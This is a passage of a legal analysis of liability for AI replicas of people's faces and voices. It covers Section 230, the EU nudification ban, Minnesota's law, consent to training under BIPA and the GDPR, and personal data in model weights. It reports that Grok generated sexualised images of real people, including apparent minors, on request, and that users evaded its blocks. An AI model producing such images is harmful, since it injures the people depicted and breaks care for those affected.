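*Cox* interprets federal copyright law, whereas the right of publicity is mainly state law, on which each state's highest court has the final say. A state court might still find *Cox* persuasive, because the majority in *Zacchini* compared the right of publicity to patent and copyright, and *Sony* borrowed from patent law to decide a copyright case.

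But a state court could instead start from ordinary tort law, which can hold a person partly responsible for harm if they knowingly give the wrongdoer substantial help. Suppose a singer tells a voice-cloning service that a particular customer is selling songs in her voice, and the service keeps generating them. That knowledge might be enough to make the service liable under the tort rule, though it would not be under *Cox*.

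The tort rule suits this example better. To stop one infringer, Cox might have had to cut off internet access for a whole household, and it could not tell which member was responsible. The voice service can see which account is making the songs and close it without affecting anyone else.

### Section 230 and generated material

A developer sued under state law might also rely on Section 230, which generally stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. The service is not protected for material it helped to create, even in part.

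In a 2008 case about the housing website Roommates.com, a federal appeals court held that a service loses its immunity under Section 230 if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. A video model fits that description well, because a user types only a few words, including a film star's name, and the model supplies her face and movements, which are the whole basis of her claim. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, the politicians who wrote Section 230, said in 2023 that it did not cover generative AI, although their opinion does not bind a court.

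The maker of a voice cloner has a slightly better argument, because the user supplies both the recording and the script. But the cloner generates speech that the person never uttered, so its maker cannot disclaim responsibility in the way the maker of a word processor can, since a word processor adds nothing to what people type. Section 230 probably does not protect either product.

If a court disagreed, the result could depend on where the claimant sued, because federal appeals courts are divided on whether state publicity law falls under Section 230's exception for "any law pertaining to intellectual property."

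In *Perfect 10 v. CCBill* (2007), the publisher of an adult magazine sued companies that provided payment and hosting services to websites carrying stolen pictures of its models. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, held that Section 230's exception for intellectual property law covers only federal law, because otherwise an online service would have to comply with a different law in every state. Section 230 therefore barred the publisher's state-law publicity claim.

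In *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021), the Third Circuit reached the opposite result by two votes to one. A shop's security camera had photographed Karen Hepp, a television newsreader in Philadelphia, and the picture had appeared in a dating advertisement on Facebook. The majority held that her claim under Pennsylvania law concerned intellectual property, so Section 230 did not protect Facebook.

The split matters more for websites that host replicas than for the generators that make them. The NO FAKES Act would settle it only for the new federal right, so the disagreement over state claims would remain.

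### Grok and sexual images of real people

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women in photographs. Grok often posted the results as public replies. Users generated thousands of nude images of people, including minors, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. This estimate also counted images of people in underwear or swimwear, which probably explains most of the difference.

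Regulators responded within weeks. In January 2026 the European Commission opened a formal investigation of X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* also mentions formal investigations by Britain's Ofcom and Information Commissioner's Office and by Ireland's data protection regulator. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in New York over explicit images of her, arguing that Grok was not a reasonably safe product.

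xAI has itself gone after users. MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reports that the company has begun suing people who it says evaded Grok's blocks to make sexual images without consent. The company also says that its image tool, Grok Imagine, has "rigorous protections" against such pictures.

The division between publishers and suppliers is hard to apply to this episode, because when Grok replied in public with an altered photograph, its operator arguably both published the image and supplied the tool. A rule on publication could cover those replies, but it would not cover pictures the same model sent privately to the user, which lawmakers also wanted to stop.

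#### The European ban

The European Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the EU's AI Act did not include a ban on such systems. The member states' governments and the European Parliament both added one to their negotiating positions in March 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The final text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, and the ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

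It covers systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activity, without that person's explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material. A supplier violates these rules in either of two situations:

1. The supplier intends the system to make such material.
2. Such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that users can obtain without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it and to correct misuse.

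The first situation describes a nudification app, while the second could apply to a general-purpose model. In the second situation, a model must be able to produce such material to fall under the ban, but that ability alone is not enough. The preamble states that the ban should not stop developers from improving their systems' technical ability to make images. In comments published in the Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Ireland had supported a ban on systems that "enable" such material but warned that it needed careful drafting. Taken literally, "enable" would have covered nearly every capable image generator.

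The preamble lists possible safeguards, such as removing material from the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and outputs, and acting on reports of abuse. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. A supplier does not need a perfect filter, but it will find it hard to show that its filter works without testing it. According to the preamble, testers may need to try to produce child abuse images to check a system, where national law allows this.

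The rule is harder to apply to open weights. The AI Act distinguishes a model from a system, which usually includes other parts such as a user interface. A developer that releases only weights might therefore argue that it has not supplied a system. But under the preamble, suppliers are expected to correct misuse in ways that are reasonable for their method of release, such as open source. A developer that cannot recall its weights could at least fix the next version.

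A user can download an adapter, a file that adds nudity to an ordinary image model, and load it in a few minutes. If loading it counts as a "significant technical modification", the base model's developer is not responsible for the result. If it does not count, few open image models could comply, because other people can make such an adapter after release. Treating it as a significant modification is more sensible when the developer took reasonable care, since the person who made the adapter is a more obvious target. But a developer should not be able to use this argument if its own model produces the images without an adapter.

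The ban would not have covered much of what Grok did, because it excludes pictures of people in revealing clothing if no intimate parts are visible. A supplier may still offer to put a stranger in a bikini. The ban also leaves out many users, since the AI Act's definition of a "deployer" excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A student who uses an app to undress a classmate in a photo therefore has to be dealt with under criminal law.

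Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Enforcement may start slowly. By June, only eight member states had named the authorities that would enforce the ban, according to a report cited in ComplexDiscovery's *EU Rewrites the AI Act’s Clock and Bans Nudification Tools*. In late November, 81 members of the European Parliament complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework, The Brussels Times reported. These delays should matter less for Grok, because the EU's own AI Office supervises systems built into very large online platforms, as well as many systems whose developer also made the underlying model, according to Cuatrecasas.

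#### Minnesota

Minnesota's proposal became law in May 2026 and took effect on 1 August. Anyone who owns or controls a website, app or other service "must not allow a user to access, download or use" it to nudify an image or video, as quoted in the Minnesota House's *New law bans access to nudification technology*. The person shown can sue, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $500,000 each time a company breaks the rule.

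Minnesota's deepfake law doesn't require proof that the company intended or knew about the image, so Kosseff (2026), in *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment*, describes it as a strict-liability law. A company with an excellent filter could still owe a penalty if one user got past it. This law comes closest of the new rules to making a company liable for what its model can do, although someone has to use that capability before the company pays.

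*Nudification technology* (Davis and Pampuch, 2026), a summary for the state House, describes an exemption for software that requires a human creator to apply substantial technological or artistic skill. This protects ordinary photo editors, since artists have always been able to paint a nude body under a real face. But it also creates an odd incentive, because a supplier might escape the law altogether by making its general-purpose generator harder to use, while making it safer should only reduce the penalties.

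xAI sued on 27 July and asked for an urgent order two days later, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The company called the law an "overbroad, content-based ban on free speech". The US Justice Department filed in support of xAI, as Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, reported. On 4 September Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. On 2 October the Eighth Circuit put the law on hold during xAI's appeal. Its order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026), so it reveals little about which arguments persuaded the judges.

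The law's weakest point is probably that it doesn't require proof that a company acted knowingly or carelessly. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made booksellers liable for obscene books even if they didn't know what was in them. The Court feared that booksellers would stock only what they had read, and that the public would lose access to lawful books. An image company facing $500,000 for each mistake has a similar reason to refuse lawful requests. Minnesota can answer that a bookseller sells what other people wrote, whereas an image generator makes the picture itself. That is a good reason to hold the company to a higher standard, but not to give careful and careless companies the same penalty.

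#### Britain

British ministers chose to regulate tools by their purpose. In February 2025 the government introduced the Crime and Policing Bill, which included an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying a tool made or adapted to create images of child sexual abuse, with a maximum sentence of five years. The offence would cover an adapter trained for this purpose, even if nobody had used it. In November 2025 the government proposed letting authorised testers check whether ordinary models could make such images, because a developer who ran such tests without permission could be committing a crime.

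On 18 December 2025, shortly before the Grok episode, ministers announced that they would also make it an offence to create or supply nudification tools, and they repeated the promise in January 2026. The offence would suit apps that advertise undressing as their main feature, but it would be much harder to use against Grok, whose makers can point to its many other uses.

| Rule | What makes the supplier liable | Do safeguards matter? | Status |
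|---|---|---|---|
| **NO FAKES Act**, all kinds of replica | Purpose, lack of other commercial use, or marketing | No | Awaiting a Senate vote |
| **EU ban**, intimate and child-abuse material | Purpose, or a foreseeable result combined with missing safeguards | Yes, for systems with another purpose | Applies since 2 December 2026 |
| **Minnesota**, nudified images and video | Capability, once a user exploits it | Not as a defence | In force on 1 August 2026, on hold since 2 October |
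| **Britain**, child-abuse image generators | Purpose | No | Government bill of 2025 |
| **Britain**, nudification tools | Purpose | No | Promised in December 2025 |

### Should developers have a duty of reasonable design?

The second part of the European rule is a duty of reasonable design. A developer may offer a product that could cause harm but must take sensible precautions against foreseeable misuse. Lawmakers could extend this duty from sexual images to replicas in general by making the NO FAKES safe harbour depend on it.

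#### The case for a duty

The company that develops and runs a generator can often prevent harm more cheaply than anyone else, because it can add one check that applies to every customer. The person copied can do almost nothing in advance, since a few seconds of speech from a voicemail greeting may be enough to clone a voice. A platform can act only after somebody uploads the result. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that accident law should generally place the cost of an accident on whoever could avoid it most cheaply, and here that will often be the company.

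Scale strengthens the argument. If the estimate for Grok is roughly right, Grok made more than 270,000 sexualised images a day. Courts could not handle that many separate claims against users, and most victims would never find out who had typed the request. xAI's lawsuits may deter some users, but suing them one at a time cannot replace a working filter. The company in *Cox* made 32 terminations after more than 163,000 notices, which shows how little a company may do when it has no duty to act.

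The harm is also easy to foresee. After January 2026, a developer could no longer credibly claim to be surprised that people used an image editor to undress strangers. A company that sells voice cloning can likewise predict that some customers will clone people's voices without their consent.

#### The case against it

Lawful and unlawful replicas can be identical. A woman who has lost her voice to disease may use an old recording to speak again, and a fraudster may use the same recording to impersonate her. Both would make the same request, and the model cannot detect which one has her consent. Sexual images are an easier case because a filter can detect nudity in the output, and a company can refuse all realistic nude images of real people without making a general-purpose product much less valuable. Refusing all realistic voices of real people would remove a voice cloner's main function.

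This objection rules out a duty to block every unauthorised replica, but not a duty to ask about consent. A hosted service could ask the speaker to read a new sentence aloud before cloning their voice. It would have to offer people who can no longer speak another way to prove who they are.

A second objection is that a student who publishes a speech model cannot pay a team to test filters and answer complaints, as a large company can. The problem is worse for open weights, because anyone who runs the model on their own computer can remove a consent check from the surrounding code. If the law required effective control after release, it would in practice ban open voice cloners. These models have benefits, including privacy for patients who do not want to send recordings to a company.

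The usual reply, also found in the European preamble, is that what counts as reasonable depends on the developer's circumstances. For a small open project, it might mean testing the model before release and not advertising it for impersonation. But "reasonable" is an uncertain standard for someone who cannot afford a lawyer. A short statutory list of required steps would be fairer to small developers than an open-ended duty, even though it would go out of date sooner.

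The third objection is that companies will block too much. A developer that can be sued for a harmful replica, but not for refusing a lawful request, will tend to refuse. It might block every politician's name and so prevent satire along with fraud.

A formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947 helps to show how much this matters. A precaution is reasonable if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of taking it, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a service makes a million voice clones a month and a consent check costs one cent per clone, so the monthly burden is $10,000. Without the check, 10 of the million clones would cause an average loss of $5,000 each, or $50,000 in total. If the check prevents all 10, it is clearly worth having.

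Suppose the check also turns away 2% of innocent customers. That is 20,000 refusals if each customer makes one clone. If the average clone is worth $3 to the customer, the refusals add $60,000 to the burden, bringing it to $70,000, and the check costs more than it saves. These figures are invented, but they show that the case for a duty can depend more on wrongful refusals than on the price of the software. For sexual images, the loss to each victim is usually much greater and the value of the blocked requests is usually lower, so the same calculation favours a duty.

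The EU was therefore right to start with intimate material and to let careful developers avoid liability. For other replicas, a narrower duty on hosted services would be easier to justify. A service could keep the NO FAKES safe harbour as long as it asks for evidence of consent before cloning a voice and acts when somebody proves that a customer is copying them. How well these safeguards work is a separate technical question, but neither would require the service to guess which replicas are lawful.

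Neither condition would do much about models with open weights. Once someone has downloaded a voice-cloning model to their own computer, its developer cannot ask for consent or close an account, so the person copied has to rely on the rules that apply to the user and the publisher.

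## Consent to training on a person's face or voice

A company that downloads 50,000 hours of radio to train a speech model may need the broadcasters' permission, even if the model never reproduces any of their voices. This can be true even when the company has not published a replica or supplied a tool for copying a particular person. The requirement would come mostly from laws that have little to do with likeness.

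The right of publicity, which covers uses of a person's identity, does little to help the broadcasters. Training takes place inside a company, usually draws on thousands of people at once, and may produce nothing that the public could recognise. Google (2026) relied on this point in June when defending itself against musicians who had sued over its song generator, Lyria. It argued that Illinois's publicity statute applies only when a person's identity helps sell something. It cited a 2022 case that a magazine subscriber lost because the publisher had sold her details as part of a list but had not used them to advertise the list. A singer's recording in a training set is used in much the same way.

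David Greene, a former radio host, is suing Google over a voice in NotebookLM. Google tried to move the case to federal court by arguing that his real complaint was about copied recordings, which federal copyright law governs. In the *Order Granting Motion to Remand* (2026), Judge Charles Breyer of the US District Court for the Northern District of California sent the case back to state court because Greene's claims concerned the voice the product generates, not the recordings used to train it. But Breyer added in a footnote that copyright law would displace Greene's unfair competition claim if that claim rested on copying alone. State publicity law can therefore protect Greene against an imitation of his voice, but probably not against the training by itself.

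### Copyright and the Beijing voice case

Copyright applies to training more directly, because a developer has to copy recordings to train on them. In the United States, the developer may not need permission if the copying is fair use. Two California judges found in June 2025 that AI training on copyrighted works was fair use, though for different reasons, according to Crowell & Moring's *Fundamental Copyright Principles Underscored in AI Context* (2025).

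Even if other courts disagree, a developer would often need permission from someone other than the person recorded or photographed. A record company usually owns a singer's recordings and a photographer usually owns a portrait, so the developer could license both without speaking to the singer or the sitter.

In April 2024 the Beijing Internet Court decided a case about an AI version of a voice actor's voice. The actor, surnamed Yin, had made recordings for a media company, which owned the copyright. The company had agreed to the recordings being used to train AI, but Yin had not. She later discovered that other people were using the AI voice, which had passed through several companies.

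| Company | What it did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Media company | Supplied Yin's recordings to the software company and allowed it to use them | Damages, shared with the software company |
| Software company | Built a text-to-speech voice from one of the recordings and sold it | Damages and an apology |
| Cloud platform | Hosted the product for sale | Not liable |
| Reseller | Ordered the product for the app's operator | Not liable |
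| App operator | Offered the voice to its own users | An apology, but no damages |

The court awarded Yin 250,000 yuan, or about $35,000, in damages. China's Civil Code protects a person's voice by applying its rules on portraits, and the court held that this protection extends to an AI voice if listeners can link it to the person. The media company's copyright did not allow it to let others turn Yin's voice into an AI product, so the software company needed her own consent. The app's operator owed no damages because it had bought the voice through ordinary commercial channels and was not at fault.

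The ruling is a strong precedent for treating a speaker's consent as separate from the copyright owner's. It is a weaker precedent for the 50,000 hours of radio, because Yin won partly on the ground that people could recognise her in the product.

### Contracts and union agreements

Performers can also protect themselves by contract before they record anything. California's AB 2602, in force since January 2025, makes a contract term on digital replicas unenforceable if it meets all three of these conditions:

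- it lets the employer use a replica for work that the performer would otherwise have done in person;
- it does not describe the intended uses in reasonably specific terms;
- the performer had neither a lawyer who negotiated the replica rights, with the commercial terms clearly stated in a signed document, nor a union agreement that addresses replicas.

Under AB 2602, an actor who signs away "all digital rights" without advice is protected, but one whose lawyer negotiated an equally vague term may be bound by it. The law does not mention training, so a studio that owns an actor's footage could train a model on it without triggering the law, as long as it did not use the model to replace the actor with a replica.

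The 2023 film and television agreement of SAG-AFTRA, the American union for screen actors and other performers, requires a performer's clear and conspicuous consent to a replica, with a reasonably specific description of its use. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Digital Replicas* (2024) distinguishes replicas made in connection with a performer's job, for which the producer may scan the performer, from those created independently. The producer pays for the days the performer would have worked in person if the replica is job-related, while the two sides negotiate the price of an independently created one. The producer also needs an actor's consent before naming the actor in a prompt for a synthetic character with that actor's recognisable eyes, nose, mouth or ears.

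The agreement gave performers no equivalent right over training. SAG-AFTRA's *Instagram Live Q & A on AI* acknowledges that an outright ban was unattainable and that none of the Hollywood guilds won a requirement for express consent to training. The union kept its right to argue that other law requires consent. SAG-AFTRA also told its members that a producer may refuse to hire a performer who withholds consent to a replica, which weakens that protection.

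Other agreements focus on replicas too. According to DLA Piper (2025), the 2025 commercials contracts require 48 hours' notice before a performer provides services for a replica, or less if the producer hires the performer at shorter notice. Under the video game agreement that members ratified in July 2025, performers can suspend consent to new replica material during a strike.

The newest film and television agreement runs from 1 July 2026 to 30 June 2030, according to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026). AI CERTS's *AI Labor Rights Cemented In SAG-AFTRA Deal* reports that training a commercial AI system on union performances now triggers mandatory bargaining. If that is right, the union has gained the right to bargain over this training, but not a veto for each performer.

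The agreement also restricts "synthetic performers", AI-generated characters that do not copy anyone in particular. Producers state that they do not intend to use one in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value", according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan*. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* notes that the two sides did not define that phrase, but a producer must show that the synthetic performer has an advantage over both a union performer in person and a replica of that performer. In arbitration, the union may seek more than the wage a human would have earned.

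This is a sensible way to protect jobs, because it limits a model's effect on performers' work whether or not anyone can trace the training data. But the agreement binds only the producers who signed it, so it doesn't cover a technology company that has no contract with the union and trains on broadcasts from the internet.

### Biometric privacy in Illinois

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 (BIPA) is the American law closest to a general rule on consent to training. It requires a company to give written notice and obtain a written release before collecting a "biometric identifier", which includes a voiceprint or a scan of face geometry. The Act excludes photographs, and an ordinary recording is not a voiceprint, but using software to extract measurements from either without this notice and release can violate the Act, even if nobody publishes a replica.

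In May 2026 a group of Illinois journalists, podcasters and audiobook narrators sued nine companies under the Act: Adobe, Amazon, Apple, ElevenLabs, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Samsung. Loevy & Loevy's *Eleven Labs BIPA Complaint* (2026) alleges that ElevenLabs extracted voiceprints from the plaintiffs' published recordings and built them into its speech models. It also says that ElevenLabs seeks approval from celebrities such as Michael Caine before generating speech in their voices, but never asked the plaintiffs about training.

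Matthew Kugler, a law professor at Northwestern University, said these claims could let plaintiffs avoid the fair use defence they could face in a copyright case, according to ABA Journal's *Musicians in this state are suing AI companies under biometric privacy law*.

#### What counts as a voiceprint

BIPA does not define "voiceprint". Google argues that it means a record of an individual's vocal features that can identify the speaker. According to Google, the musicians' own complaint describes Lyria's training as chopping up anonymised recordings and mixing them together, which would not isolate anyone's voice. Google also released the weights of a related 800-million-parameter model, and notes that the musicians have not found a voiceprint in it.

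An earlier appeals ruling on faces supports Google. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that a "face signature", a string of numbers computed from a photograph, fell outside BIPA because it could not identify the person who sued. But BIPA can still apply to a company that never identifies anyone. In *Delgado v. Meta*, a federal judge in California refused to end an Illinois woman's voiceprint case before trial. Barnes & Thornburg's *The Voiceprint You Didn't Mean to Create* concludes that a company runs a risk if it processes voice data in ways that could identify people, even if it never does so.

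The outcome may therefore depend on how a company trains its model. ZONOS3-Mini's developers used a speaker encoder, which represents a voice as 192 numbers. If it processed a named broadcaster's podcast, those numbers would look a lot like a voiceprint. A song generator that learns directly from short pieces of mixed audio may never compute anything similar. Likewise, an ordinary image model may never measure a face during training, whereas AnyPhoto's developers relied on face-recognition scores.

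It would be odd if consent depended on this engineering choice, since the narrator has contributed her voice either way. But BIPA is a law about identifying people, and its drafters were thinking of fingerprint scanners rather than speech generators.

#### Proof, geography and damages

The plaintiffs also have to show that a company used their recordings, and companies rarely publish a full list of their training data. Shopifreaks' *Google and Meta move to dismiss voice actors' AI training suits* (2026) reports that the two companies asked judges in late July 2026 to dismiss the voice workers' suits, arguing that the complaints contain no facts showing that any plaintiff's voice was used. The judges do not appear to have ruled yet. A right to refuse training is hard to enforce if people cannot find out who trained on their recordings.

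The Act also requires a connection with Illinois. In 2024, Google defeated a suit over an IBM face dataset because the residents who sued had not shown that Google's alleged violations took place in the state (Kim, 2024, *Google Defeats BIPA Suit Over IBM Face Dataset, For Now*).

Under the Act, a person can recover $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. The plaintiffs argue that they can recover separately under five parts of the Act, which would allow up to $25,000 per person. A company that trained a model on 10,000 Illinois speakers could owe between $10 million and $250 million. The plaintiffs also want the court to order ElevenLabs to destroy its models or retrain them without the disputed data.

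A company can avoid much of this risk if people agree to its terms. In September 2026, Meta defeated a separate voiceprint suit under California law because the judge found that the plaintiff had authorised the use of his voice data (Kimery, 2026, *Meta defeats California voiceprint suit as judge finds data use authorized*).

### European data protection

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a recording or photograph of an identifiable person is personal data, whether or not anyone extracts measurements from it. A company needs a legal basis to train on it, but consent is only one option. Most developers would prefer to rely on "legitimate interests", which does not require asking each person.

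The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, explained how this works in the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). A developer has to pass three tests. For the company with 50,000 hours of radio, they might work as follows:

1. The company needs a lawful, clearly stated and real interest, such as building a reading service for blind people. "Future AI products" would probably be too vague.
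2. The training must be necessary for that interest. If 5,000 hours or a licensed collection would work as well, the company should use that instead.
3. The broadcasters' interests and rights must not outweigh the company's. Regulators consider, among other things, what people could reasonably expect, where the company found the recordings and whether the broadcasters know that they are online.

The third test is the hardest for voices. A broadcaster who expects strangers to listen to her programme may not expect a company to use it to build her replacement. The company can strengthen its case by reducing the effect on her, such as by removing names or letting people opt out before training starts.

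The GDPR's stricter rule for biometric data often requires explicit consent, but it applies only when a company processes the data to identify someone uniquely. A developer that uses a speaker encoder to make better clones can say it has a different purpose. BIPA may therefore protect speakers better than the GDPR here, because it focuses on what the data can do rather than why a company uses it.

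When a company relies on legitimate interests to train on personal data, people can also object for reasons connected with their particular situation. The company must then stop using their data unless it can show compelling grounds that override theirs. In May 2025 a court in Cologne, Germany, refused to stop Meta from training AI on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta had let users opt out by filling in a form. The form works for account holders who see the notice about it, but it is less useful to someone who appears in a friend's photographs or a narrator whose audiobooks are on someone else's website.

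Technical opt-outs have the same weakness. Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues note in *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026) that the file listing what web crawlers may collect belongs to the website's owner, who may not be the right holder. Some crawlers ignore the file. An objection made after training is even harder to honour, because deleting the recording does not change the model.

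### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

The *AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act* (2025), a US Senate bill from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would be stricter than Europe's rules. It would let people sue anyone who uses, collects, processes or otherwise exploits their data, including to train AI, "without express, prior consent". A company could not rely on its own legitimate interests instead of consent, and it could not make people agree to data uses beyond what its product reasonably needs. The bill would also leave stronger state laws in place and invalidate agreements that force people into private arbitration.

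Hawley introduced the bill on 21 July 2025, and it went to the Senate Judiciary Committee the same day. wtfvote.us' *AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act* lists no later action. Unless Congress passes the bill before its current session ends on 3 January 2027, the senators will have to introduce it again.

### Would training consent stop unauthorised replicas?

If Congress passed the bill and every developer obeyed it, the film star in the first test case would benefit most. Users could no longer get her likeness just by typing her name if she refused permission. But Hutiri and colleagues point out that developers can train new models on the output of old ones. A model could therefore learn her face from pictures that an older model had generated, without using any photographs of her. To close this loophole, the consent rule would also have to cover synthetic pictures of her.

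A consent rule would do much less about adapters. Making an adapter is also training, so a fan who made one from a singer's recordings without her consent would break the rule. Her claim would be simpler than under the tool rules, because she would not have to prove the adapter's primary purpose. But she would rarely learn of the adapter until the fan shared it or published a song made with it. European law may not help her before then either, because the GDPR does not apply to purely personal activities.

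A rule requiring consent to training does not protect people copied through reference conditioning, because the model is not trained on them. A developer could follow the rule and still release a model that can clone the face or voice of someone outside its training data.

Requiring consent for training might not cost much. In January 2023 Microsoft researchers described VALL-E, a speech model that could imitate an unfamiliar speaker from a three-second recording. They had trained it on 60,000 hours of English speech from about 7,000 people, mostly volunteers reading out-of-copyright books. A company that paid 7,000 consenting speakers $1,000 each would spend $7 million, a small sum for a business like ElevenLabs, which is worth $11 billion according to the complaint. VALL-E's clones were less convincing than today's, and a developer limited to paid recordings might have to accept lower quality.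 Consent from the 7,000 speakers also wouldn't protect the millions of other people whose voices the model could copy.

Requiring consent to the use of a clip is more promising than requiring consent to training. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill is worded broadly enough to cover a cloning service that processes a recording of a stranger. BIPA may already cover a service that extracts a voiceprint or face geometry from an upload. A proposed class action in Illinois accuses the company behind Grok of collecting biometric data from users who upload photographs of their faces to edit, according to Law360's *SpaceXAI's Grok Sued For Breaking Ill. Law With Face Scans*. If that claim succeeds, someone whose photograph another person uploaded could make a similar argument. Neither the bill nor BIPA would achieve much when the user runs the model on a home computer.

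Requiring consent for training is a poor way to prevent replicas because it blocks only one way of making them. It mainly helps people famous enough for a model to have learned to associate their name with their face or voice.

### Other reasons to require consent

People may have a claim to be asked before a company trains a model on their face or voice, even if refusing would not prevent any replica of them. An audiobook narrator can lose work to a synthetic voice that sounds nothing like her. The ElevenLabs complaint puts traditional narration at $250 to $400 per finished hour, so a ten-hour book costs $2,500 to $4,000. ElevenLabs' Pro plan costs $99 a month. It seems unfair for a company to build the cheaper product from narrators' recordings and pay them nothing.

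Individual payments would probably be small, though. The complaint alleges that ElevenLabs earns more than $500 million a year and trained on the voices of hundreds of thousands of people. If the company shared 10% of that revenue equally among 200,000 people, each would receive about $250 a year, less than the narrator's fee for one or two hours of finished audio. Part of the problem, as Hutiri and colleagues explain, is that a recording's value to listeners has no direct connection with its value for training a model, so a prizewinning narrator's recordings may add no more than an amateur's clean ones.

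Bargaining power is a better reason for requiring consent, but only if people can refuse together. A developer that needs thousands of voices can easily do without any one narrator, and an actor who needs a job may sign whatever terms the producer offers. A union that can withhold a large share of the professional recordings in a language can negotiate over pay, credit and what the model may do, which is why the reported training clause in SAG-AFTRA's 2026 agreement is valuable. An individual right to consent would mostly add another box to tick, and it would favour companies such as Google and Meta, which can ask billions of users.

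Hutiri and colleagues also object that consent to training is all or nothing. Once somebody agrees, they have no direct control over how, where or for how long anyone uses the model. The researchers propose checking consent each time a user makes a request, so that a singer could allow her voice in a school project but refuse it for an advertisement. They work for Sony AI, whose parent company owns a major record label and would gain from detailed licensing. Their idea is still sound for hosted services.

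The dignity argument does not depend on money. A journalist may not want her voice to help build a product for telephone fraud or propaganda, even if no listener could detect her contribution. Warren and Brandeis, who thought people should decide how far others may use their private expression, would have understood her objection. But broadcasters speak in public, and human performers have always learned from them. Ula Hedwig did not need Bette Midler's permission to study her singing. The journalist's complaint seems weak if a model has only learned from her how English speakers pause between clauses, but it is much stronger if the company has stored a numerical profile of her voice, labelled with her name.

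The same distinction helps answer the objection that universal consent is unworkable. Large image models train on billions of pictures, and a single street photograph may show 40 strangers whom nobody could trace. But a model is unlikely to learn what any one of those strangers looks like, since older models in Verma and colleagues' study needed hundreds of captioned pictures of a person. Lawmakers could require consent when a developer links recordings or pictures to an identified person or builds a profile of their face or voice, and let people who appear only incidentally opt out. The developer would then have to contact only people it had already singled out.

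## Whether the weights contain the person

If a company trains a model on a singer's voice but does not release the model, rules on publication and on purpose-built tools give her little protection. She would have a stronger claim if the weights counted as her personal data or as a copy of her recordings, because data protection and copyright law can both apply to a file that nobody has used yet. No court appears to have decided whether weights contain a person's likeness, but European regulators and judges have considered whether they contain personal data, lyrics, melodies and photographs.

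### Personal data in the weights

The GDPR covers information about identifiable people but not anonymous information. In a December 2024 opinion, the EDPB, the board of European privacy regulators, rejected the argument that every trained model is anonymous because it holds only numbers. The opinion treated two groups of models differently.

A model designed to provide information about the people in its training data can never be anonymous. The Board's first example is a generative model fine-tuned on a person's recordings to mimic their voice. An adapter trained on the singer's recordings therefore contains her personal data as soon as training ends, whether or not anyone runs it.

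For all other models trained on personal data, the answer depends on whether people can get that data out. The Board accepted that information may remain "absorbed" in the weights even if the developer never intended it. Such a model is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data directly from the weights or obtain it by querying the model, even by accident. Regulators have to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, taking into account the cost, the time and the available technology.

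A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of obtaining personal data from it is insignificant for every person in the training data. If an image model draws a film star whenever a user types her name, that alone brings the whole model under the GDPR. Few capable image models are likely to meet this standard. Jambert and De Cicco (2025), who work for the Board's secretariat, acknowledged in *The EDPB Consistency Opinion 28/2024 on AI models* that the bar for anonymity is high.

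A model that contains personal data is not automatically unlawful. Its developer needs a legal basis for using it, and people can ask for their data to be erased. The harder problem is a model whose developer had no legal basis for the training. The Board described three scenarios:

1. The developer goes on using a model that contains personal data. Regulators decide case by case whether the unlawful training makes the later use unlawful too. If the developer relies on its legitimate interests, the unlawful training counts against it.
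2. Another company uses the model. That company should have checked where the data came from and whether a regulator or court had found a violation. Riskier uses call for a more thorough check.
3. The developer makes the model anonymous before anyone uses it. The GDPR then no longer applies to running the model, so the unlawful training does not affect its later use. The developer has to demonstrate that the model is anonymous.

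The third scenario can't help someone who trained an adapter on the singer without a legal basis, because a model made to mimic her voice is never anonymous. It may not fully protect other developers either, because regulators can punish the original training in all three scenarios. The Board's list of possible measures ranges from a fine to erasing the model.

### The Hamburg view

Five months earlier, the Hamburg data protection authority's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) had argued nearly the opposite, that language models store no personal data.

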